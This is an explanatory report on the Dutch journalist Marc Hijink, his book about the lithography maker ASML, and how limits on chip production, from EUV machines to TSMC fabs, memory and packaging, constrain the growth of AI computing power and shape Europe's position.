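# Marc Hijink on chips as the bottleneck of the AI race

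## Who is Marc Hijink, and what does his reporting rest on?

Marc Hijink (born 1969) is a financial reporter and technology columnist at the Dutch daily newspaper NRC. He is best known for *Focus: The ASML Way*, a book about ASML, the company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven that builds machines other companies use to make computer chips. ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of the electronics group Philips, and for decades few people outside the industry had heard of it. It is now the most valuable technology company in Europe. The chips that run AI models depend on its machines, so ASML, once a subject for the business pages, is now part of the story of the AI race.

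### How an AI chip gets made

Companies that train and run AI models need computing power, or compute, and they get most of it from GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia dominates GPU design. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia designed more than 90% of the chips used for AI and manufactured none of them. It relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to the Dutch research institute Clingendael, the Taiwanese market leader, TSMC, accounts for around 60% of foundry production, and more than 90% for the most advanced chips.

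TSMC's factories, or fabs, make many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc about 30 centimetres across. Lithography uses light to project the chip's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*. Each machine is roughly the size of a double-decker bus and has more than a hundred thousand components. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*.

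Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies TSMC with lithography machines. Nearly all publicity for Hijink's book includes the figure that roughly 90% of the world's chips come from fabs that use ASML machines. That figure covers chips of every kind, including those in coffee makers. ASML's monopoly is in machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). In the older technique, which uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), it still has two Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. UX Magazine's *The Biggest Company in AI You've Never Heard Of*, a podcast page about Hijink, incorrectly credits ASML, which makes no chips, with producing 90% of them.

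### From the chip shortage to a book

Hijink is a journalist by training. He studied communications and journalism at Radboud University in Nijmegen, worked as a reporter at the regional newspaper De Gelderlander and edited the Dutch editions of PC Magazine and ZDNet, according to his book's website (Focus – the ASML Way's *about Marc Hijink*). He has written a technology column for NRC since 2006. The Dutch Foundation for Literature (Letterenfonds' *Marc Hijink*) lists his subjects as the semiconductor industry, trade wars, geopolitics, cybercrime, telecommunications, social media, AI and algorithms.

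Hijink had reported on ASML for years before he got inside it. He described how he gained access in *What made ASML so successful today*, a 2024 interview with Judy Lin for the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia. During the global chip shortage of the coronavirus pandemic, he asked ASML whether he could follow the company behind the scenes as it dealt with its supply chain problems. Governments were also putting pressure on the company at the time. After a year he published a long article in NRC, and a book publisher asked whether there was more in it. Hijink then told ASML that he wanted to write a book and to check what he heard there against third and fourth sources, and the company agreed.

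The book draws on about three hundred conversations and on-the-spot reports spanning more than ten years, according to a late 2023 interview with Hijink in Computable, a Dutch magazine for IT professionals. He travelled to Asia and the United States and spoke to ASML's pioneers and current leaders, as well as politicians in Brussels, Washington and The Hague. In the German town of Oberkochen, he saw the vacuum chambers in which the optics company Zeiss, an ASML supplier, measures the mirrors for EUV machines. In Linkou, Taiwan, he visited an ASML facility that cleans such mirrors and compared it to a car wash.

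Accounts differ slightly on how long Hijink spent inside the company. The usual figure is three years, and Computable's interview says "over three". But Computable's review of the book says he followed the company from the inside from 2021 and took leave to write in 2023. The book was in shops by the end of that October, which makes the period a little under three years. UX Magazine's "decades of embedded reporting" is wrong because it combines his ordinary newspaper coverage with his period of access.

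The Dutch original, *Focus. De wereld van ASML*, was published by Balans and has 320 pages in forty short chapters, according to Letterenfonds' *Focus*. The English paperback, Hijink's *Focus The ASML Way* (2024), followed on 11 April 2024. A third, updated English edition came out in November 2025 (publisher's description on AbeBooks). The edition matters for what the book says about AI, because Hijink did most of his reporting during the pandemic chip shortage, before AI chips became the main source of pressure on the industry.

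### What access to ASML bought, and what it may have cost

Hijink says ASML paid nothing towards the book and did not interfere with its contents. The Fonds Bijzondere Journalistieke Projecten, a Dutch fund for in-depth journalism, supported the work. ASML helped set up conversations and let him look around its laboratories. He told Computable that the company was not necessarily happy to see him write about Chinese hackers stealing its data. In *Marc Hijink*, an episode of the Curious Worldview podcast, he said ASML wanted an objective portrait, a mirror in which it could look at itself.

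These assurances come only from Hijink and his book's website, but there is no particular reason to doubt them, and the book contains enough that a company would rather keep quiet. The grant also removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Hijink still depends on ASML's goodwill, however, because he covers the company for his newspaper, and he told Lin that he remained grateful for the opportunity.

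The clearest benefit of Hijink's access is news that outsiders did not have. When Computable asked him for the biggest revelation in the book, he named ASML's 2019 purchase of Mapper, a bankrupt company in Delft that had developed an alternative technology for chip machines. Mapper was in danger of falling into Chinese hands. ASML bought it under pressure from the Pentagon, he said, and a Dutch state secretary came to Veldhoven to stress the importance of keeping it in Western hands. His second example was about espionage. Other reporters had already established that former employees took trade secrets from ASML, and Hijink found that one of them had gone to work for the Chinese technology company Huawei.

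He also found problems in ASML's daily operations, despite its reputation for precision. In 2021 the company opened a new distribution centre with new stock management software, and the combination failed so badly that staff used pen and paper to get parts to the right place. Hijink attributed this to the focus on technology that had made the company successful. Its leaders plan ten to fifteen years ahead, but he thinks they forget what else a large company needs and perhaps also overestimate themselves.

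On Curious Worldview, Hijink also called ASML's handling of human resources a huge problem. Much of his book is about Martin van den Brink, the technical chief who helped build the company from its first years and retired in 2024. *ASML. Het mirakel in Veldhoven dat Brabant ontwricht* (2023) ("the miracle in Veldhoven that disrupts Brabant"), a review of the book by the economics columnist Menno Tamminga, portrays Van den Brink as far-sighted and, on balance, keen on cooperation, but also as a man with fits of rage, whose manner other managers copied so often that the staff had an abbreviation for it. An anonymous member of the supervisory board told Hijink that micromanagement and deadline stress pervaded the work. But Hijink also reported that 95% of new employees were still at ASML after a year.

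Later events are consistent with the view that ASML had outgrown its management, but do not prove it. In late January 2026 ASML said it would cut about 1,700 management roles. By May it had agreed a social plan with the unions, and a spokesperson said the final number could be several hundred lower, according to NL Times' *ASML reaches deal with unions to reduce forced layoffs amid restructuring* (2026).

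The third fault is political. ASML grew up after the Cold War, when export rules were loose, and its people saw politics as "a fuss", Hijink told Lin. Tamminga described the consequence more sharply than Hijink did in that interview, saying that until a few years before the book, ASML had built up no political allies beyond the Dutch economics ministry, which has little diplomatic influence. When Washington began to press for limits on sales to China, the company had nobody powerful to turn to.

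None of this reads like the work of a reporter captured by a company. If his access influenced him, it shows in his choice of protagonist and in whom he credits. Hijink told Computable that Asia had a lead of more than five years over its American competitors thanks to ASML, because TSMC and Samsung used EUV machines for mass production in 2018 and Intel was only starting to do so in 2023. The dates are a matter of record, but crediting ASML for the lead is an interpretation that suits the company. ASML offered the machines to Intel as well, and TSMC and Samsung had to take the risk and do the engineering to make them profitable.

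A similar tilt shows in how he talks about lobbying. In September 2026 he said on Dutch public radio, in NPO Radio 1's *Hoe belangrijk is ASML voor Nederland?* ("How important is ASML for the Netherlands?"), that the former chief executive Peter Wennink could phone the prime minister's office, and that Wennink had to threaten, or at least subtly hint, that ASML might leave before the government put money into the region. Hijink was frank about how a large company gets its way, but he interpreted it generously, saying Wennink was really speaking for several hundred Dutch companies that make complex technology. Perhaps he was, but ASML stood to gain the most.

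Hijink's perspective can be checked against a second book on ASML, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), by Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc. It covers the international struggle over the company, and Baazil discusses it in *Klem tussen Amerika en China*, an episode of the podcast Betrouwbare Bronnen. Much of the action takes place in government offices. In 2019 Charles Kupperman, a deputy national security adviser in the White House, discovers that no other company in the world can do what ASML does, and American pressure on the Dutch government follows. Baazil thinks the real story revolves around Taiwan rather than Veldhoven. The accounts of Wennink also differ. Computable's review of *Focus* describes him as a diplomat who stays on speaking terms with both Americans and Chinese, while the podcast's summary says he offended his hosts at the White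 House. Both descriptions may be accurate, since they could refer to different meetings or reflect different sides' views of the same ones.

This makes Hijink a strong source on ASML, its suppliers and its dealings with the Dutch government. He is one well-informed observer among many on how much Nvidia can sell, how fast TSMC can build and how far Chinese fabs have come, so claims on those subjects have to rest more on other people's figures.

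### Reception and recent work

Reviewers seem to have liked the book, though this judgment rests mostly on praise that its publisher and author selected. De Volkskrant, a Dutch daily, praised Hijink's humour, pace and ability to make difficult material digestible. Chris Miller, whose *Chip War* is the best-known history of the industry, called his analysis of ASML's rise "unparalleled". According to the book's website, Focus – the ASML Way, the jury of a Dutch prize for management books was impressed that he made the company's geopolitical problems accessible to a broad public. Computable recommended the book, especially for its clear explanations of the technology. Tamminga found it a fascinating picture of growth and growing pains, and disclosed that Hijink was a former colleague. The praise is mainly for storytelling and clarity, so it is less useful for judging whether the book is right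 on contested points.

The English edition also gave Hijink an audience abroad. In September 2024 he discussed it at an event of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as *How ASML Came to Dominate Chipmaking* (2024). In the autumn of 2025 he was a guest on at least two English-language podcasts. One, *ASML, chips and geopolitics* (2025), covered the book and then the technological cold war between the United States and China. Another, from UX Magazine, discussed how ASML's machines connect to GPUs and the AI built on them.

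His newspaper work is harder to follow from outside the Netherlands, because many of his articles are in Dutch and behind a paywall. The most relevant title of 2026 is *ASML gaat samenwerken met Taiwanese chipgigant TSMC om zijn nieuwste chipmachines te upgraden* ("ASML to work with Taiwanese chip giant TSMC to upgrade its newest chip machines"), which NRC published on 8 September. The headline gives only the article's subject. His current views are easier to find in the radio interview he gave four days later, just after a research trip to China. He said Chinese manufacturers had already copied other kinds of machines that a fab needs, and their government was promoting these alternatives, but ASML's machines remained hard to copy.

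His published interviews and the descriptions of his book present AI as a source of demand for chips and a reason for governments to fight over them. They focus on the supply and control of chips and don't cover AI safety, meaning whether AI systems themselves are dangerous and how to prevent harm from them. Other Dutch writers have connected chips to AI safety. In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in de Volkskrant that only organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control should be allowed to buy ASML's most advanced machines. Van Gerven (2026) rejected this proposal in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*.

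## How does AI demand run into the limits of chip production?

The AI demand that Hijink describes reaches ASML only through other companies, each with its own limits. ASML sells to chipmakers, and Hijink told Lin in 2024 that only five or six of them are important customers.

### From a data centre to a mirror factory

Suppose a cloud company, which rents out computing power, orders 100,000 GPUs for a new data centre. Deciding to spend the money may take weeks, and Nvidia can accept the order just as quickly. Nvidia then has to book wafers at TSMC, which also makes chips for Apple and AMD. Each wafer spends months in the fab because chips are built up layer by layer, and this accounts for most of the wait as long as TSMC has room for the order.

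Once TSMC's fabs are full, it has to build another, which takes years. A fab needs clean rooms with almost no dust in the air, hundreds of machines from many suppliers, and trained workers. Morales (2026) reported in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* that the United States could be short 157,000 chip workers by 2030, and that only 3% of its engineering graduates go into chipmaking.

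Hijink told Lin that suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the optics, and the Dutch manufacturer VDL build about 80% of an ASML lithography machine. If ASML has to double its output, he said, its suppliers have to double theirs too. ASML has 5,100 suppliers in all, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

Zeiss is at the far end of this chain. Hijink said its mirrors are so flat that a laser beam bounced off one could hit a golf ball on the moon. He compared the measuring chambers he visited to submarines cut in half. He said the technology he saw there would lead to chips in phones and AI systems about five or six years later. A plant like this is hard to expand quickly because the measuring equipment is as specialised as the product, and few people know how to use either.

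Financial risk also slows expansion. If a cloud company overestimates demand, it can order less the next year, but a mirror maker is left with a factory that is useful to only one customer. People in the industry remember past downturns, which Hijink said brought ASML close to collapse every couple of years in its early days.

Each step generally takes longer to expand than the one before, but ASML can raise its output faster than TSMC can build a fab, as long as ASML stays within its existing buildings. On its July 2026 call with investors, ASML said its planned growth for 2027 and 2028 needed no new clean rooms, and that it would have to work out any further growth with its suppliers, according to *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the call from the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog.

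### How an EUV machine prints a chip

The light in an EUV machine comes from tin. A nozzle fires about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each drop twice. The first pulse flattens the drop, and the second turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

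Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass. The machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. Even the best mirrors absorb roughly 30% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. This is one reason the light source has to be so powerful.

The mirrors send the light to a mask, a plate with an enlarged pattern for one layer of the chip. More mirrors shrink the reflected pattern and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating where it lands, and the fab then washes part of the coating away, etches the bare places or fills them with new material, and coats the wafer again for the next layer. *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* (Vels, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already need dozens of exposures each, and that future generations may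 need hundreds. Demand for lithography can therefore grow faster than the number of chips.

A simple formula describes how fine the pattern can be:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k depends on the rest of the process. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between lens and wafer, use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. Their wavelength divided by their aperture is 143 nanometres. Ordinary EUV machines, now often called low-NA, have an aperture of 0.33, which gives 41 nanometres. High-NA machines have an aperture of 0.55, which gives about 25. With the same k, the finest lines from high-NA machines are 40% narrower than those from ordinary EUV machines.

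Most of the chips behind the often-quoted 90% figure are made without EUV. Some layers of an advanced GPU need EUV, where ASML has its monopoly, but fabs print many others with DUV. A fab with enough EUV machines but too few DUV machines therefore can't finish the GPUs the cloud company ordered.

Hijink told Lin in May 2024 that ASML was already selling and shipping its High-NA machines although they didn't work properly yet. ASML and the chipmaker then tune the machine together in the fab. He found it somewhat crazy that anyone would pay so much for a machine that might never work, but he thought the practice tied customers to ASML and helped the company meet deadlines.

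Hijink's description of unfinished High-NA machines was right for 2024 but is now out of date. ASML's *Strategic report* records that by the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines and that one machine had reached its full specification at a customer's site. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Intel was using High-NA for some layers of a laptop processor in high-volume production, with yields (the share of chips that work) matching those of ordinary EUV.

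### The boom reached ASML late

AI companies had been spending heavily on GPUs for more than two years before much of that money reached ASML. As late as October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. Three months later, in *AI boom finally reaches Veldhoven*, van Gerven (2026) quoted ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying it had been "a bit frustrating" to hear about AI investments while chipmakers did not add capacity. Fouquet said chipmakers were now more confident that AI would last.

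In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 low-NA EUV machines and around 130 immersion machines that year. It planned to make 30% more of both in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. The release is unclear on whether the second increase starts from the 2026 or the 2027 level, so the last column gives a range.

| Machines per year | 2026 | 2027, planned | 2028, under study in July |
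|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | about 65 | about 85 | about 104 to 110 |
| DUV immersion | about 130 | about 170 | about 208 to 220 |

By October, ASML was warning that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would no longer fully meet demand, as Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reported. The company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML expected 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, up 35% to 38% from €32.7 billion in 2025. It had at first promised only that 2026 sales would not decline.

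ASML adds more chipmaking capacity than the number of machines it sells suggests, because newer machines work faster. The current low-NA model processes 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than its predecessor's 160. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Upgrading is the quickest way to raise output for a chipmaker that can't get a new machine soon enough, and strong demand pushed ASML's service and upgrade sales above its own forecast in the third quarter.

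TSMC gave similar warnings. On 4 June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the company could take years to meet demand, especially from American customers, according to Nieuws.nl's *TSMC* (2026). In December Wei said publicly that TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers because "they did not give us enough tools", which left it unable to make enough wafers. Edser (2026), in *'They did not give us enough tools'*, also quotes him as saying that the suppliers kept falling short on deliveries while TSMC kept expanding. Wei directed this criticism at the chief executives of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, according to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*.

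Wei's complaint is good evidence that machines were scarce in December 2026, but it omits that TSMC's own caution contributed to the shortage. In January, Fouquet had made the opposite complaint, that chipmakers heard the same AI forecasts as everyone else and held back. TSMC could not have machines in its fabs in 2026 that it had not ordered in 2024. Its caution was understandable, since TSMC would have borne the loss on an empty fab. Wei also has customers to placate, and it suits him if they blame someone else.

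Scarcity also affects prices. In July, *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* (Hsiao, 2026) described a rumoured plan by ASML to charge more for its machines, which it rarely does, and a looming confrontation with TSMC over the increase. If ASML raises its prices, Nvidia and the companies that buy its GPUs will eventually pay part of the increase.

### What a fifth of a fab buys

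In June 2026 Hijink estimated that a fifth of the investment in a new fab goes to ASML's machines, according to Tamminga (2026) in *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte* ("Cancelling Elon Musk is absurd"). The rest has to cover the building, the clean rooms and all the equipment from other suppliers.

Tamminga applies the estimate to Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans in Texas, whose first phase would cost $55 billion. A fifth of that is $11 billion (about €9.5 billion), more than a fifth of ASML's expected sales for 2026. High-NA machines cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026), so $11 billion would buy about 27 at that price. A real fab would buy a mix of High-NA, low-NA and DUV machines, so it would get more than 27 for the same money.

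The same calculation for TSMC's $165 billion programme in Arizona gives $33 billion for lithography. That is probably too high, because the programme also includes packaging plants and a research centre. The one-fifth share is a rule of thumb for advanced fabs, and a fab that makes older kinds of chip without EUV would spend less on lithography. Even so, the estimate shows why ASML can't easily supply one more large customer. A single project of Terafab's size would take up a large part of ASML's output for a year, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are already waiting for the same machines.

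### The September agreement

On 8 September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced that they would lead a move to larger masks for High-NA machines, as Hijink reported in NRC the same day. The agreement addresses a drawback of High-NA that matters for AI in particular. The optics shrink the mask's pattern more in one direction, so a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual area on the wafer. The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* explains that the largest AI chips don't fit in that area.

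A fab can get around this by printing each half of the chip from a separate mask, but the halves have to line up almost perfectly. This stitching complicates production, can introduce alignment errors and slows the fab down considerably, according to HotHardware's *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck*. A 12-inch mask would make stitching unnecessary. ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, said larger masks could raise the output of High-NA machines by 40%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026).

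The announcement was also a change of course for TSMC. In May, DIGITIMES's *ASML to deliver first High-NA chips within months despite cost concerns* (2026) described TSMC as holding back while Intel pushed ahead. TSMC had doubted that the machines' extra productivity was worth their price. It now intends to use them in high-volume production from 2030, at first with 6-inch masks. Samsung and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix are both aiming for 2028.

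None of this helps with the current shortage. ASML expects to fall short in 2027 and 2028, but the joint release from TSMC (2026) and ASML targets 2031 for a pilot line for the masks and 2033 for their use in production. Mask makers will also need new equipment, so the plan adds work for some suppliers before it reduces work for the fabs.

### Is ASML the bottleneck?

Fouquet asked himself this question at a conference in Antwerp in May 2026. According to Vels, he answered that there is a bottleneck, because nobody has ever built capacity on this scale at this speed. He did not say that ASML was the bottleneck, but that the whole chain was under pressure, from equipment to energy. He has an interest in spreading the blame, but evidence from elsewhere in the industry supports him.

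A GPU for AI is useless without fast memory close to it. In July, Wang's *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market* (2026) reported that the trade body SEMI attributed a historic shortage of memory chips to the AI boom. Two months later, memory was still the industry's most conspicuous shortage and prices were rising, according to IO+'s *ASML, TSMC and Samsung target more productive chipmaking* (2026). The GPU and its memory then need advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit with very short connections. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) named memory and packaging, rather than lithography, as the growing constraints on companies that want GPUs. In September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed packaging and a shortage of equipment among the things that could slow expansion.

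Strictly speaking, a chain has one bottleneck at a time, the step with the least capacity. If that step is packaging, an extra EUV machine adds no GPUs this year. The bottleneck can move within months, though, as companies expand one step and run into the limits of the next. The limits also overlap. ASML told investors in July that memory makers were expanding and that their newer chips had more EUV and immersion layers, so part of the memory shortage traces back to the same lithography machines. Two of the three suppliers Wei singled out, Lam Research and Applied Materials, don't make lithography machines. They mainly make equipment that deposits and etches material.

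Calling ASML the hardest supplier to replace is more accurate than calling it the bottleneck. A memory shortage can ease when any of several manufacturers builds a fab, but chipmakers have no other source of EUV machines if ASML can't deliver enough.

Limits on production hold the growth of AI computing power below what customers would pay for, but that growth is still very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Computing power can grow much faster than the 30% a year by which ASML plans to raise its output, partly because ASML's machines last for years and each year's deliveries add to those already at work. AI chips can also take wafers that would otherwise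 have gone to phones, and newer designs do more calculations per wafer.

AI can also improve through better algorithms, not just more compute. The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically assumed. The number of EUV machines is therefore a poor guide to how capable next year's models will be. Yet Anthropic calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new algorithms. Hijink's chain explains who can get compute and how soon, but it explains much less about how well they use it.

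### ASML as a user of AI

ASML uses the chips that its machines help to make. Hijink said in TaiwanPlus' *The Inside Story of ASML's Focus and Business Strategy With Marc Hijink* that lithography machines produce enormous amounts of data and that better printing requires more measurements. ASML has been switching to GPUs such as Nvidia's to process this data, because AI models can find patterns in it and make better predictions. Vels lists other uses, including designing the machines, spotting irregularities during manufacturing and finding defects too small for conventional inspection. ASML also plans to work on such tools with Mistral, a French AI company in which it has invested.

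This gives ASML another way to ease the shortage, since a machine that spoils fewer wafers yields more chips. But the company's engineers are used to tracing an error back to its cause, which is difficult with an AI model. Hijink recalled that Martin van den Brink, ASML's longtime technical chief, sometimes called AI "Voodoo Software" because the way it reached decisions was spooky and very hard to analyse afterwards. Van den Brink trusted the human approach more, though he acknowledged that AI was faster.

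## What does having ASML give Europe?

Hijink argues in *Focus* that ASML has outgrown the Netherlands and should count as a European company. He gave Lin two reasons in 2024. The first is that ASML started with a lot of European funding, and a European fund was involved in developing EUV. The second is that the Netherlands is a small country that has to hold its own against the United States and China, and ASML finds it hard to understand that a company so important to the world depends on such a small government. Hijink said ASML would like to make its problems European ones because Europe is a superpower itself.

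The funding explains ASML's origins, but it doesn't settle whose company it is now. Hijink compared its culture to a Bordeaux, a blend of Asian, European and American. The argument from size is stronger, but the EU has few powers to act on it. EU law harmonises the rules on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment, while national governments apply them, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel explains in *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026). Joint European controls would make it harder for a foreign power to pressure one member state. But national intelligence services hold the information needed for such decisions, and the EU often lacks close contact with the companies. Bruegel therefore suggests that countries share information and the European Commission gives opinions, which would still leave the Dutch government to decide on ASML's exports.

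ASML also wants European backing without much European direction. Its chief executive, Fouquet, said in March 2025 that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants" (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). In June 2026 the Commission presented a chips strategy that included emergency powers to direct supplies. Fouquet welcomed most of the proposals but objected to the Commission directing "strategic projects" (Sterling, *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*). If Brussels treated ASML as a European company, ASML would probably have to accept more of this direction.

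### A key supplier, but few chips

ASML's monopoly gives Europe no claim on the chips its machines help make. Nvidia sells its GPUs to whoever orders first and pays most. Fouquet told Bloomberg in 2026 that Europe was "quite behind" in the AI race and that the United States bought 80% of advanced chips (Zafar, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

Europe fell behind in chip manufacturing long before the AI boom. Fortune (2022) reported ASML's view that European chipmakers had almost stopped investing in advanced capacity over the previous two decades, and relied on foundries such as TSMC to make their more advanced designs. They had little reason to invest, because most European demand comes from carmakers and industrial companies, which don't need the most advanced chips. Europe also has no equivalent of Nvidia, so a leading-edge fab in Europe would have to win orders from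 American designers that TSMC already serves.

In September 2026 Frank Heemskerk, ASML's executive vice-president for global public affairs, said the company had no sales in Europe. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe's Semiconductor Paradox*, traces the remark to a Bloomberg article. Other reports differ on the period it covers. Shilov (2026), in *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*, applied it to the year so far, and WinFuture's *ASML schlägt Alarm* (2026) ("ASML sounds the alarm") to the last quarter. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *本土一台光刻机卖不出* (2026) ("Not one lithography machine sold at home"), gave regional figures for the first half of the year, which are the most likely basis for the claim because ASML had published results only up to the end of June.

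The zero covers only machines, and ASML still earns money from servicing and upgrades at European fabs, according to 凤凰网. ASML (2026) reported machine sales of €6.3 billion in the first quarter and €6.6 billion in the second, including 170 lithography machines. If Heemskerk was right, none of the 170 went to a European customer. Service and upgrades brought in another €5.2 billion worldwide, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026). The European share of that income probably explains why Fouquet could say in June that about 1% of sales were in Europe, against about 80% in Asia, according to the Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*.

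ASML sells so few machines in half a year that one new European fab could change the figure. Heemskerk also had a reason to put it bluntly, since ASML was asking the EU to help create demand for chips. But 1% is tiny, and his explanation that hardly anyone is investing in new fabs in Europe fits the longer record. However, machine sales measure new capacity, not how many chips Europe's existing fabs make.

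### Project Beethoven

ASML makes its machines in Europe, even if Europe buys few of them, and the region around Eindhoven is struggling to keep up with the company's growth. Hijink told Lin that ASML planned to double its footprint, preferably in the Netherlands because "the brain of the company" is there. About half of its employees already worked in the country, and its suppliers have to expand too. The workers need housing and transport, and the Netherlands was "having a hard time digesting all that growth".

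The national government, the province and the region together put up €2.5 billion for roads, technical education and affordable housing in the area so that ASML would stay. The plan followed hints about leaving that Hijink attributes to Wennink. Its code name was Project Beethoven, which Hijink thinks is a play on Veldhoven. Fouquet later said the company had absolutely no plans to expand abroad any more, according to Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication.

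ASML could have paid the €2.5 billion for Beethoven itself. Its net income in the third quarter of 2026 alone was €5 billion, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But it can't buy a building permit or a place on an overloaded electricity grid. In September 2025 the opposition MP Joris Thijssen warned of a "huge" risk that ASML could not expand because of uncertainty over grid capacity and nitrogen pollution permits, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. The minister, Vincent Karremans, could not guarantee the permits, but he was prepared to give ASML priority over other grid users. Other companies in the region would then wait longer, and the €2.5 billion doesn't account for that delay.

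A year later ASML broke ground on its new campus in Eindhoven. According to Hsiao (2026), in *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*, the site could eventually hold up to 20,000 workplaces, and ASML employs more than 44,500 people worldwide. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and his predecessor, Dick Schoof, both attended. Hijink discussed the campus on NPO Radio 1 that week and said the Dutch economy would grow by 1.4% the following year, with about a fifth of that growth coming from ASML and the companies around it. That is almost 0.3 percentage points from one industry, which explains the politicians' interest. Relying on one industry for so much growth also exposes the country to any fall in spending on AI chips.

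Beethoven only partly fits Hijink's European thesis. Dutch authorities paid for it to keep ASML in the Netherlands rather than in Europe generally. During the 2025 debate, the MP Claire Martens-America urged the minister to take the matter up with other EU countries, since the Netherlands hosts companies that others would like to have. But the benefits do cross borders, and ASML's foreign suppliers are a better reason to call it European than the subsidies it once received. On the radio, Hijink compared an ASML machine to a cathedral that needs many kinds of craftsmen, and said that the company's suppliers come from Germany and France as well as Brabant, the province around Eindhoven.

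### The investment in Mistral

In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. ASML (2025) said this gave it a share of about 11%. The deal made ASML the largest shareholder and valued Mistral at almost €12 billion, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML confirms €1.3 billion investment in French AI firm* (2025). ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, joined Mistral's strategic committee, which has an advisory role.

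ASML said it invested in Mistral to use AI models in its products, research and operations, so that customers would get better lithography systems sooner. Fouquet told the Financial Times that ASML didn't "pick Mistral because they're European", and called any boost to European sovereignty an "additional benefit". Van Gerven (2025), in *The Mistral deal*, doubted that the business and sovereignty motives could be separated, arguing that helping Europe become more independent is good business in the current political climate. IO+'s *Why ASML is investing $1.5B in Mistral* (2025) went further and described the deal as industrial policy, with ASML "buying control over the AI layer" that will shape lithography.

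ASML has an 11% stake in Mistral and an advisory seat, which is too little to call "control". ASML could also have licensed AI models without buying shares, so the business reason explains the collaboration better than it explains the investment. The investment has done well so far, with ASML booking a €500 million gain in the third quarter of 2026 from revaluing the first part of its stake. It helps European independence only in software, because Mistral needs GPUs just as its American competitors do.

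Hijink discussed ASML and the AI race in Conversations with Leaders' podcast *Inside ASML* (2025), six weeks after the Mistral deal, but the published summary doesn't mention Mistral. Neither does NPO Radio 1's account of his 2026 interview. Any claim that he sees the investment as a step towards European independence would therefore be a guess.

### More factories, different chips or more leverage

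French president Emmanuel Macron took Mistral's chief executive along when he visited ASML with Jetten on 2 September 2026. At ASML, Macron talked to technology executives about strengthening Europe's industrial capacity and giving preference to European technology, according to the Élysée's *Déplacement au Royaume des Pays-Bas* (2026) ("Visit to the Kingdom of the Netherlands"). Nieuws.nl's *Jetten* (2026) reported that Jetten said the EU must itself become a tech giant. Three months later in Paris, governments and companies held the first summit of the Tech Creators Coalition, an initiative of ASML, Mistral, Airbus and five other European companies. The summit was meant to lead to new investment projects, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) ("Jetten, with Macron, lashes out at US plan to restrict ASML exports").

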